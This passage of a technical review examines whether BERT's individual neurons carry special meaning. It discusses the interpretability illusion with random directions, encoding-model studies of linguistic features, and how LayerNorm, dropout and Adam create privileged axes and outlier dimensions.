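The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging patterns with the same meaning. A neuron with one stable meaning would have had one pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues report this average only for neurons. Reporting it for random directions too could have allowed a sharper comparison, because neurons may keep the same pattern from one corpus to the next more often than random directions do, even if both are equally likely to show a pattern in a single corpus.

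The patterns also differ from the concepts in the ranking studies, because most were topics or styles, such as military conflict, programming, population statistics and quoted speech. CLS represents the whole input, so its highest values are little help in understanding how BERT marks a particular noun as plural.

### Why almost any direction shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is that the corpora differ. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its hidden state, with high accuracy for most of the four corpora, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the 768-dimensional space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region therefore needn't resemble those furthest along it in another.

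They also compared each neuron's top ten values between every pair of corpora. The two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher values than all ten from the other, so a search of both corpora combined would have shown only one of the two patterns.

Separate regions explain why the pattern changes, but not why there is one at all. The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose a sentence with hidden state x has a very high value along a direction v of length 1, and a similar sentence has hidden state y. Their values can't differ by more than the distance between them:

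|v·x − v·y| ≤ ‖x − y‖.

The close neighbours of a top-ranked sentence therefore have high values too, and may fill the rest of the top ten. If these sentences are all about songs, the direction will seem to detect songs. This can happen with any direction, so it can explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dot products to measure how similar the top ten sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. They scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but not at the 5% level for either of the two Wikipedia corpora taken separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local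 clusters, but both averages are so close to zero that the result is better evidence that clusters contribute than that they are the main source.

Unusual sentences add to the effect, because a sentence far from all the others tends to have extreme values along many directions. One Quora question about the meaning of a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons. The most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. Several neurons therefore appeared to respond to nested quotation marks because they shared the same odd sentences. The illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of sentences, so unusual sentences explain only part of it.

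The third cause is that annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. They disagreed about 38% of the random sets, and some reported patterns much more readily than others. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40 sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The illusion doesn't mean that directions in BERT are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

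- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies. It might pick out mathematical questions on Quora, for example, but have no relation to mathematics in novels.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, but moving along a line doesn't make them steadily more common.

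The top-ranked sentences for a neuron are a poor guide to which concepts it responds to. A neuron may follow a global concept while its top ten sentences also share a more noticeable feature, such as a topic. It may also combine several concepts. If a direction is an equal mixture of ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one example of each and show no pattern, even though all ten contribute to the direction.

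Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked for global concepts with a test that uses every sentence in a corpus. They sorted the sentences by a neuron's value, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often each token occurred in each group. A neuron-token pair was monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the value of neuron 275 rose. They tested 768 neurons with the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each corpus, a total of 702,720 pairs.

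| Monotonic in | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One particular corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two particular corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three particular corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four corpora | 1.9% |

Five different counts in random order would be monotonic in a single corpus 1.7% of the time, because two of the 120 possible orders qualify. The 1.9% in the last row is the share of pairs that are monotonic in all four corpora, which would happen about once in 13 million cases for a pair with no real relationship. The pairs in that row are therefore rare, but almost all reflect a real relationship. For each of them, roughly 12 to 16 pairs are monotonic in any given corpus, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues believe that many directions have a meaning only within a dataset.

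The 1.9% is slightly too high as a measure of global concepts, because it includes the roughly 0.3% of pairs in which the token became more common in some corpora and rarer in others. In 0.8% of pairs the token became more common in all four corpora, and in another 0.8% it became rarer in all four.

These results don't look like each concept has its own neuron. A rate of 1.9% means an average of about 17 tokens per neuron and 15 neurons per token. The frequency of quotation marks changed steadily with activation in 125 neurons, that of "can" in 120 and that of "was" in 97. A direction spread across many neurons would produce this result, but so would many neurons that duplicate one another.

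Bolukbasi and colleagues ran this test only along neuron axes, so we don't know whether random directions would have had as many monotonic pairs or far fewer. Repeating it on rotated axes would have been a much more sensitive comparison than annotating a few dozen sets, because the test covers over 700,000 pairs and needs no human judgement.

### Predicting the distance between two sentences

In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) instead chose the linguistic features in advance and measured how much each one affects the hidden state.

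Their encoding models are the reverse of a probe, because they predict neurons from features. Most encoding models predict one value at a time and can miss a feature whose effect is spread over many neurons. Jalouzot and colleagues therefore predicted the distance between two sentences. Their simplified formula is

D²ᵢⱼ ≈ Σ_f w_f δ_f(i, j),

where D is the distance between the hidden states of sentences i and j. The term δ_f is 1 if the two sentences differ in feature f and 0 if they don't, and the weight w_f can't be negative. If word frequency is left aside, "He smiles" and "He smiled" differ only in tense, so the predicted squared distance is the weight for tense. "He smiles" and "The boy smiled" also differ in whether the subject is a pronoun, so the prediction is the sum of two weights.

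They fitted the weights by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. They measured the fit by R², the share of variation in squared distances that the model predicts on held-out sentences. To measure a feature's importance, they shuffled its values between sentences and recorded how much R² fell. They tested the CLS state after each of the twelve layers, using sentences they generated from templates.

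In the simplest sentences, clause type ("He smiles" or "Who smiles?") was the most important feature in every layer. Tense peaked in importance in layer 5, and the subject's person ("He smiles" or "I smile") became significant only from layer 7. The features ranked in the same order in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starts.

The method can separate features that a probe can't. In longer sentences, a relative clause can modify the verb's subject or its object. Which one the clause modified had almost no effect on distances in the early layers, but its importance grew more than a thousandfold at layer 5. A linear classifier could tell which one the clause modified almost perfectly in every layer.

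Because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, these results would be the same on any axes. Jalouzot and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to each neuron separately, replacing the distance with the difference between the neuron's two values, which does depend on the axes. This produced 9,216 small models with nine features, all fitted to 522 sentences of two or three words, such as "I play" or "Which princess sang?"

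### Whole layers and single neurons

In every layer, the whole-layer model fitted better than the typical single-neuron model. From layer 4 onwards, the median fit of single neurons fell, but more neurons had an unusually good fit, and the best of them fitted almost as well as the whole layer. Combining the best neurons improved the fit further, and the fit was highest with between 10 and 100 neurons. Jalouzot and colleagues conclude that some features are distributed and others are local.

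They plot their R² scores without giving figures in the text. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how much linguistic features can explain. It applies a version of the method to whole layers of 43 other language models, all of which predict text from left to right. The rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.2 in early and late layers and 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle ones. Linguistic features therefore left much of the geometry unexplained even in the middle layers, although the scores for BERT could differ.

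A better fit for the whole layer is also weak evidence of distributed encoding, because duplicate neurons would produce the same result. The number neuron from the earlier two-coordinate example gives 97.7% accuracy alone, because its values scatter around 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars with a standard deviation of only 0.5. If half the pairs of sentences differ in number, whether a pair differs explains only 47% of the variation in the neuron's squared differences. For ten such neurons with independent scatter, it explains 90% of the variation in their squared distance, even though each neuron encodes number very well by itself.

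### Groups of specialised neurons in layer 5

Jalouzot and colleagues then grouped the neurons in each layer by which features mattered for them. In layer 5 they found five groups. Four each specialised in one feature (clause type, subject type, tense, or whether the subject is animate), and the fifth contained the remaining neurons. In each specialised group, the main feature was about ten times as important as any other.

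Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) published a shorter version under the same title, in which layer 5 has six groups.

| Main feature of the group | Neurons in the group | Selective for that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clause type (question or statement) | 258 | 258 |
| Tense | 136 | 130 |
| Subject type | 127 | 99 |
| Verb frequency | 126 | 71 |
| Subject animacy | 101 | 95 |
| Subject gender | 20 | 11 |

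By this count, 664 of the 768 neurons (86%) are selective for the main feature of their group. This is the most direct support so far for the view that BERT's neurons have individual linguistic roles.

The two versions differ on how general the result is. The abstract of the 2025 version describes specialised groups "in all layers", but its results cover only layer 5. In the 2024 version, layers 1 to 3 have two groups, one for clause type and one for subject type, and layer 4 adds a group for animacy. Layers 6 to 12 each have only a group for clause type and a catch-all group, and according to the text, these later layers don't separate the features. The 2024 version is the better guide here because its results are fuller, and they show the richest specialisation only in layer 5.

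### How specialised a random axis would look

Neither version compares the groups with groups found on rotated axes. That comparison matters because the importance score greatly magnifies small differences between features. Jalouzot and colleagues used an untrained BERT and the 25 retrained models to check the whole-layer results, but those results are the same on any axes.

Suppose changing the tense of a sentence moves a neuron's value by a, and changing the animacy of the subject moves it by b. When the differences are squared, the two features get weights of a² and b². Shuffling a feature adds an error proportional to the square of its weight, so the importance scores are proportional to a⁴ and b⁴. If tense moves the neuron twice as far as animacy does, its importance score is 16 times as high. For a score 10 times as high, tense only has to move the neuron 1.78 times as far.

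Random axes often show gaps of this size. The table gives the share of random axes on which one feature's importance would be at least ten times that of every other, if each feature moved the hidden state along its own random direction and the features were uncorrelated, equally strong and equally balanced in the sentences.

| Number of features | Random axes with one dominant feature |
|---|---|
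| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 9 | 13% |

If the nine features were equally strong, chance would produce far fewer selective neurons than the 2025 table seems to show, although Jalouzot and colleagues may count a neuron as selective when the gap is smaller than tenfold. But the features aren't equally strong. If clause type moves the hidden state much further than any other feature, it will dominate many axes, whichever set of axes one uses. The 258 neurons for clause type are therefore the easiest to explain without assuming that features align with neurons. A weak feature would rarely dominate a random axis, so the groups for weaker features, such as animacy, are harder to explain this way and may well reflect a real alignment in layer 5.

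In the 2024 version, Jalouzot and colleagues also divided each neuron's importance scores by its R² before grouping, so that they could compare neurons with good and poor fits. As a result, a neuron that depends only slightly on tense can look as specialised as one that depends on it strongly, if no other feature affects it. Tense affects the neurons in the tense group more than any of the other eight features does, but it may explain little of their behaviour.

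### Layers, sentences and methods

The two studies conflict somewhat less when compared at the same layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated the final layer, where Jalouzot and colleagues found only a clause-type group and a catch-all group, so they too would have had trouble giving most of its neurons a single meaning. But the difference in layers can't explain the whole conflict, because Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. Neither team examined layer 5 with ordinary text.

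The choice of sentences probably matters at least as much. The short sentences have almost no topic and vary in little besides the nine features. If a neuron responds mainly to songs and slightly to tense, these sentences can reveal only its response to tense. They also cover a far narrower range of language than any of the four corpora. The groups in layer 5 could therefore be dataset-level concepts, whose neurons respond to tense in sentences of two or three words but not in a novel. Jalouzot and colleagues had three other sets of sentences, with up to 25 features, but grouped the neurons using only the short ones. A simple check would be to measure whether the tense neurons also separate past from present in Wikipedia and in novels.

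Ordinary text can also hide a feature that a neuron does follow. Every sentence in the Quora corpus is a question, so if a neuron is more active for questions than for statements, its top ten sentences there will reflect some smaller influence, such as a response to songs. In a corpus that also contains statements, its top ten might all be questions. One pattern the annotators found in the novels was indeed "questions". A neuron's pattern can therefore change between corpora even if its response to clause type stays the same.

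The methods also differ in what they can detect. The annotators could name any pattern they noticed, but they saw only the sentences where a neuron's value was highest. People notice topics more readily than grammar, so annotators might miss that ten sentences are all in the past tense if they are also all about wars. The encoding models use the full range of a neuron's values, but they can only assign importance to nine listed features, so they can't show that a neuron responds to songs, for example.

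The comparison with random directions is the more direct test of whether the neuron axes are special, and it gives no sign that they are special in the final layer. It used a small sample and a loose definition of a pattern, so it could have missed a modest effect. The groups in layer 5 are a more specific finding about grammar, but without a comparison with rotated axes, nobody knows how surprising they are.

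Even if the groups are real, each concept would have many neurons. In layer 5, tense would have 136 and clause type 258. With that much duplication, training probes on random subsets of neurons or setting neurons to zero could give much the same results as if each concept were stored in a distributed direction.

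## What BERT's architecture and training do to its axes

Comparing neurons with randomly rotated axes makes sense only if something in BERT could make the two differ. If a network handled its hidden state only by adding vectors and multiplying them by matrices, any set of axes would work equally well. But BERT's normalisation step, the noise added during training and the algorithm that adjusted its weights all treat each neuron separately. The clearest result is a pair of neurons with values so extreme that BERT works badly without them, though they seem to have little to do with grammar.

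### The symmetry argument

Attention and the feed-forward block both work on the hidden state in the same general way. Each multiplies it by a matrix A, processes the result, multiplies that by another matrix B and adds the outcome to the hidden state. Leaving out normalisation,

h′ = h + B f(A h),

where f covers everything that happens inside the block, including the activation function on the feed-forward units.

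Now choose any rotation R and replace every hidden state h with Rh. To compensate, replace A with ARᵀ and B with RB. Since RᵀR undoes the rotation, the block computes

Rh + RB f(ARᵀRh) = R(h + B f(A h)) = Rh′.

The new hidden state is exactly the old one rotated. If we also multiply the embeddings by R, and the matrix that produces the word scores by Rᵀ, the two networks give the same probabilities for every input. So for any network that stores grammatical number in one neuron, there is another that spreads it over all 768 and makes the same predictions. This is why Elhage and colleagues expected the hidden states of a Transformer to have no privileged basis.

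### The gains in LayerNorm

LayerNorm breaks the symmetry. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, give its formula for a vector x as

yⱼ = γⱼ (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the 768 values in x, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each neuron j has its own gain γⱼ and its own bias βⱼ, both learned in training. Of the four operations in the formula, only one treats the neurons individually:

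- Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). This singles out one direction, but the direction has equal weight on every neuron.
- Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole vector according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change.
- Adding the bias is no obstacle, because the rotated network can add Rβ instead.
- Multiplying by the gains stretches each axis by a different amount.

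To see what a rotation does to the gains, write them as a matrix D with γ₁ to γ₇₆₈ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rotated network would need RDRᵀ in its place. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is

Σₖ Rᵢₖ Rⱼₖ γₖ.

If every gain has the same value g, the sum is g when i = j and 0 otherwise, because the rows of a rotation are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix is then unchanged. If the gains differ, a random rotation almost always produces non-zero entries off the diagonal. With two neurons, gains of 1 and 3 and a rotation of 45 degrees, for example, the matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 3 becomes

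(2, −1)
(−1, 2).

The first output now depends on both coordinates. LayerNorm has only one gain per neuron, so it cannot store the −1. The rotated network therefore has a different architecture from BERT, not just different weights.

Renumbering the neurons still doesn't change the model's output, as long as each keeps its own gain. LayerNorm can therefore make some neurons special, but it doesn't determine their indices.

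The position of LayerNorm also matters. BERT applies it after each addition, so that h′ = LayerNorm(h + F(h)), where F is the attention or feed-forward block. GPT-2 and most later text-generating models apply it at the start of each block instead, so that h′ = h + F(LayerNorm(h)). In those models, the output of LayerNorm goes only to the block's first matrix, A. If x̂ is the vector before the gains and bias, then

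A(Dx̂ + β) = (AD)x̂ + Aβ.

Replacing A with AD and setting all the gains to 1 therefore gives the same network. In such a network, the gains never touch the hidden state that passes from layer to layer. In BERT they do, because the normalised vector both enters the next block and bypasses it to join the next addition, where it still needs its separate gains.

LayerNorm thus allows BERT's neuron axes to be special, but how special they are depends on the gains learned in training. If the gains had stayed nearly equal, the axes would be close to arbitrary.

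### Dropout favours spreading a signal

Dropout adds noise only during training. Devlin and colleagues used a rate of 0.1, so it sets each value to zero with 10% probability and divides the rest by 0.9 to keep the average the same. BERT applies dropout to each block's output just before adding that output to the block's input. Because dropout zeroes coordinates individually, its effect depends on the choice of axes.

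Suppose a block writes a signal of size a along a direction u of length 1, and a later step reads it along the same direction. With a dropout rate of p, the average reading is still a, but the noise has a standard deviation of

a √( p/(1 − p) · Σ uᵢ⁴ ).

During training, dropout sets each neuron to zero one time in ten, so a signal on one neuron disappears altogether that often. For a signal of size a, the resulting noise has a standard deviation of 0.33a if the signal is on one neuron, about 0.02a if it lies along a random direction, and about 0.01a if it is spread evenly over all 768 neurons. Dropout therefore makes single neurons less reliable than other directions for storing a concept. This favors spreading a signal out or keeping several copies, which may be one reason why BERT has so many neurons that nearly duplicate one another. The experiments on training described below didn't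 vary dropout, so the size of this effect in BERT is unknown.

### Adam keeps separate statistics for each weight

Google trained BERT with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's steps. Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, moves the weights in proportion to the gradient g, which records how the error changes with each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

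m ← b₁m + (1 − b₁)g and v ← b₂v + (1 − b₂)g²,

where b₁ and b₂ are fixed rates slightly below 1. It then changes the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where η sets the overall step size. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, so on the first step the ratio is simply 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the gradient.

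Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, as an example with two weights shows. If the gradient is (3, 1), SGD moves against (3, 1) whichever axes we use. Adam's first step moves against (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before training, the same gradient becomes (1.4, 2.8). Adam then moves against (1, 1) on the new axes, which is (1.4, 0) on the old ones, so its step has a different direction.

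Adam updates weights, which are linked to the axes of the hidden state. Each row of the matrix B contributes to one neuron, so rotating the hidden state mixes the rows. Adam keeps separate averages for each weight, so its updates depend on the original, unmixed rows.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) examines the same asymmetry in a simple model whose weight matrix is a product of two factors, W = UVᵀ. Rotating both factors, to UQ and VQ, leaves W unchanged. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry, with or without momentum. So do the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo and a version of Adam that scales all the weights by one shared number, but standard Adam and the related RMSProp do not. When the weights start small, gradient descent also tends towards solutions of low rank, which use few independent directions, while Adam does not.

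### Kurtosis

To find out whether a trained network has special axes, researchers often measure the kurtosis of its hidden states. For a set of values x with mean μ, it is

E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²,

where E is the average over the set. The fourth power gives extreme values a large influence. A normal (Gaussian) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some researchers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

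Elhage and colleagues calculate the kurtosis of all the neuron values for a single token, then average it over many tokens. If each feature of the text lies along a random direction, its contributions to the neurons look like draws from a normal distribution. The sums of these contributions also look normally distributed, so the kurtosis should be 3.

A single neuron with a large value can raise the kurtosis far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If 767 neurons have normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 91. A random rotation brings it back to about 3 by spreading the large value across all the axes.

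A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with individual neurons could have normally distributed values.

### Experiments that changed the training

Elhage and colleagues trained a Transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 neurons per hidden state. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 neurons had a value beyond ±6 somewhere in a large batch of text, and the kurtosis was far above 3. They then tested possible causes one at a time.

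They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses a single gain for all neurons, so it works the same way on any axes. The model performed equally well, and its kurtosis was at least as high as before. So standard LayerNorm wasn't needed to produce special axes in this model.

Next they rotated the finished model, multiplying its matrices by R or Rᵀ as in the symmetry argument, and the error hardly changed. This ruled out the idea that rounding in computer arithmetic makes the model depend on its axes. It also means a network can have very distinctive axes without needing them to make its predictions.

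Finally, Elhage and colleagues built random rotations into the model before training. In one version, every block applied the same rotation to the hidden state when reading it and rotated its output back. The hidden state passed between layers then had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the rotated vector inside the blocks had tails about as heavy as in the original model. The special axes had therefore appeared in the vector the weights operate on, not in the one passed between layers. In another version, each block had its own rotation, and the heavy tails nearly vanished everywhere. They suggest that the layers build up the outliers together, which is only possible if the layers share axes. Both versions learned as well as the original. By elimination, they provisionally concluded that the Adam optimizer was responsible for the special axes.

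Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024). They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis was more than 100 with Adam and about 0 with SGD. They chose such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. They list as an open question how Adam's separate averages lead to outliers.

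Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, varied the optimiser and the normalisation together in a version of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. They also designed an optimiser called OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step on the rotated axes and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's speed but removes its link to the neuron axes. In the table of their results, lower perplexity means better predictions. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others.

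| Optimiser | Gains in the normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per neuron (LayerNorm) | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One per neuron, no mean subtraction | 380.9 | 26.7 |

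The last two rows matter most for BERT. The outliers returned once each neuron had its own gain, even though the optimiser no longer favoured the neuron axes, so Adam is not the only possible cause.

All the models in the table also use a modified attention that lets a head ignore every token. A model with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam and one shared gain had a kurtosis of 323. Most of this probably comes from the first token of the text. In models of the same size trained for longer with OrthoAdam and ordinary attention, the kurtosis was 446 for the first token and 20 for the others.

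BERT uses Adam, a gain for each neuron and ordinary attention. In these GPT-2 models, each of the three was enough to produce outliers without the other two. Caples and Neuhaus, by contrast, removed the outliers by changing only the optimiser. The two results may be compatible, since Kaul and colleagues didn't combine SGD with separate gains, and the models differ in size and training text. But all this evidence comes from models that generate text from left to right. None of these studies retrained BERT, whose gains act on the hidden state more directly than GPT-2's do.

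In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) compared three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2) and found larger outliers in those with more extensive training. They attribute this to long training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They also traced the outliers to the few directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. For the largest value in layer 9, the top three directions supplied 19% of the magnitude in CLIP and 99% in SigLIP2.

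This is weaker evidence about hidden states. The three models differ in more than how long they were trained, and the measurements come from feed-forward layers, where the activation function already sets the axes apart from other directions. A strongly amplified direction also does not have to line up with a single neuron, so the finding explains why some values are large but not why they fall on particular axes.

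### Most BERT neurons look ordinary

For most of BERT's neurons, the shape of the distribution of values gives no sign that the axes are special. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, collected 224,970 token vectors from BERT-base and examined each neuron's values. The first neuron and ten others chosen at random closely matched a normal distribution. The average kurtosis over all 768 neurons was 3.96.

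Wang and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of one neuron's values across many tokens, while Elhage and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of one token's values across many neurons. The two results can differ. If a neuron always has a value close to −10 while the others stay near 0, it greatly increases the kurtosis for each token, but its own values across tokens may still be normally distributed around −10.

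Kurtosis does provide some evidence about how neurons encode concepts. A neuron that switched clearly between two values, like the number neuron in the earlier two-coordinate example, would have a kurtosis of about 1.7 over nouns. A neuron that stayed near 0 but jumped to 10 for one token in a hundred, with a standard deviation of 1 around each value, would have a kurtosis of about 27. Most of BERT's neurons seem to do neither. Their values look like the sum of many small influences, as would be expected along a random direction too.

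Some neurons are exceptions, with much heavier tails than the rest. Kurtosis averaged 3.96 across neurons, with a standard deviation of 3.38. Since kurtosis can't fall below 1, that much variation means some neurons are far above the average. A neuron with a nearly normal distribution could also still be linked to grammar, because its average could differ slightly between nouns and verbs without visibly changing the overall shape.

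### Two neurons that BERT can't do without

The most direct evidence of special axes in BERT comes from its LayerNorm parameters. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for neurons whose gain and bias in a layer's final LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the average. They counted a neuron as an outlier dimension if it met this condition in at least half of the layers. In the version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters, the two outlier dimensions are neurons 308 and 381 (counting from 0).

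To disable a neuron, the researchers set its gain and bias to zero in all twelve layers, which changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters. They then measured the model's error in predicting masked words as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. The error was 2.30 for the full model, 2.44 with neuron 381 disabled, about 3.3 with neuron 308 disabled and 4.53 with both disabled. Disabling both lowered the probability of the typical right word from about 10% to about 1%. Disabling two random neurons gave an error of 2.31.

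Disabling the outliers does more damage than their size alone would explain, because they occupy the same position in every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled the 24 largest gains anywhere in the model, along with the matching biases, the error rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases raised it to 3.42.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the test on BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks and averaged the results over five training runs (*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, 2022). The first two rows of the table give accuracy in per cent, and the other two give correlations multiplied by 100.

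| Task | Full model | Two random neurons off | 308 off | 381 off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.8 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 56.9 | 56.4 | 47.3 | 33.8 | 15.9 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 89.0 | 88.9 | 56.9 | 78.1 | 35.7 |

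No random pair of neurons comes close to this effect, so these two axes are clearly not interchangeable with the others. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) found that BERT's attention matrices also give both neurons exceptionally large weights. Neuron 381 has them in the query matrices of seven layers and the key matrices of eight, which together determine how much each token attends to the others. Neuron 308 has them in the output matrices of eight layers, which write attention's results back to the hidden state.

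Outliers recur across training runs of BERT, but which neurons they occupy is an accident of training. In another training run of BERT-base, Puccetti and colleagues found the outliers at neurons 218 and 674. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that neuron 557 of BERT-base had the lowest value in 96.6% of hidden states. Kovaleva and colleagues note that copies of the same BERT model from different repositories have outliers in different places, some positive and some negative. This variation is expected from the symmetry argument, since renumbering the neurons makes no difference to the network.

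### Frequency, position and punctuation

Puccetti and colleagues link the outliers to how often a token occurs in BERT's training text. The magnitudes of neurons 308 and 381 in a token's hidden state correlated with the token's frequency much more strongly than those of random neurons did. For neuron 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most harm. For neuron 308, the correlation was highest in the early layers, but disabling the neuron hurt masked-word prediction most in the later layers. With both neurons disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words not often enough.

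The outliers also affect attention. Many of BERT's attention heads focus on punctuation, CLS and the token that marks the end of a text. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers, this pattern disappeared in an example from layer 10. Without it, the layers would mix information between tokens differently, which could explain why disabling the outliers harms performance on so many tasks.

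Luo and colleagues propose another origin for the outliers: the learned vectors BERT adds to tokens to indicate their position in the text. The vector for the first position already has its lowest value on neuron 557, and LayerNorm's gain for this neuron is among the largest in most layers. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa with Adam, one with position vectors and one without, and found outliers only in the version with them. But the version without them barely learned to predict words (its perplexity was 354, against 4.3), so it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little.

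Two other results are evidence against position as the main cause. Kovaleva and colleagues set the outlier entries of the input embeddings to zero, including those in the position embeddings, and the extreme values in later layers remained. Kaul and colleagues found that GPT-2 had about the same kurtosis with position vectors (264) as without them (283), although GPT-2 can still get some information about order from reading left to right.

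The accounts overlap because CLS always comes first and occurs in every input, and full stops are among the most frequent tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that the outlier neurons of BERT and three similar models respond strongly to full stops, to the first position or to both. None of the studies has established which of these properties emerges first in training.

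### Special axes without linguistic concepts

Timkey and van Schijndel also measured how far a few neurons dominate comparisons between hidden states. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per neuron:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

In layer 11 of BERT, randomly chosen pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, and a single neuron accounted for 88% of it. The next neuron accounted for 0.3%. Rotating the axes would leave the total unchanged but divide it differently among them. On random axes, the average share would be 0.13% and the largest of the 768 shares would typically be about 1.5%, far below the 88% on one of BERT's axes.

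This neuron also largely determines which tokens count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, the new similarities explained only about 5% of the variation in the original ones. When they instead rescaled all the neurons to have the same average and spread, the similarities between words agreed better with human judgements, except in BERT's early layers. This suggests that the other neurons contain information about meaning that the outlier had masked.

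Luo and colleagues obtained a similar result when they set BERT's outlier to zero in the finished hidden states. The similarity between the hidden states for two uses of a word then predicted slightly better whether the word had the same meaning in both (68.4% accuracy, up from 67.5%). Removing the outlier made no difference in three tasks with trained classifiers.

These findings are compatible with the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues caused by disabling the outliers, because the interventions differ. Luo and colleagues changed only the vectors that came out of the model, after BERT had finished its computation. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the neurons in every layer, which disturbed each later step. When they disabled the neurons only in the last layer, the model still worked.

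They also disabled both neurons before fine-tuning, and BERT lost only 1.4 points on MNLI, compared with 27.9 when they disabled them afterwards. With fine-tuning, the remaining neurons could therefore supply almost everything the task required. The outliers behave like components that the trained network relies on to function, not like a store of information about language.

These parameters may still carry some linguistic information. Puccetti and colleagues mention their earlier work, in which the same parameters were particularly relevant to several linguistic probes. A neuron that tracks word frequency would help a part-of-speech probe, because determiners and prepositions are far more common than most nouns. A study that ranks neurons could therefore place it near the top for part of speech even though it responds to a word's frequency rather than its grammatical category.

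An axis can thus be special without representing a linguistic concept, and two outliers don't mean that the other 766 neurons are special. LayerNorm and Adam could have made a few neurons unusual while number, tense and part of speech lie along directions that have no particular relation to the other neurons' axes.

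## Rotation tests of whether the axes are special

In ranking studies, top-ranked neurons predict a label better than random neurons do, and random neurons predict it better than bottom-ranked ones. A short calculation shows how large these gaps can be even when the concept is unrelated to the neuron axes.

### A ranking without aligned neurons

The following example is hypothetical, not measured from BERT. Suppose singular and plural nouns are equally common, and their average hidden states are 2.5u and −2.5u, where u is a random unit vector in 768 dimensions. The averages are therefore 5 apart. Each neuron also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

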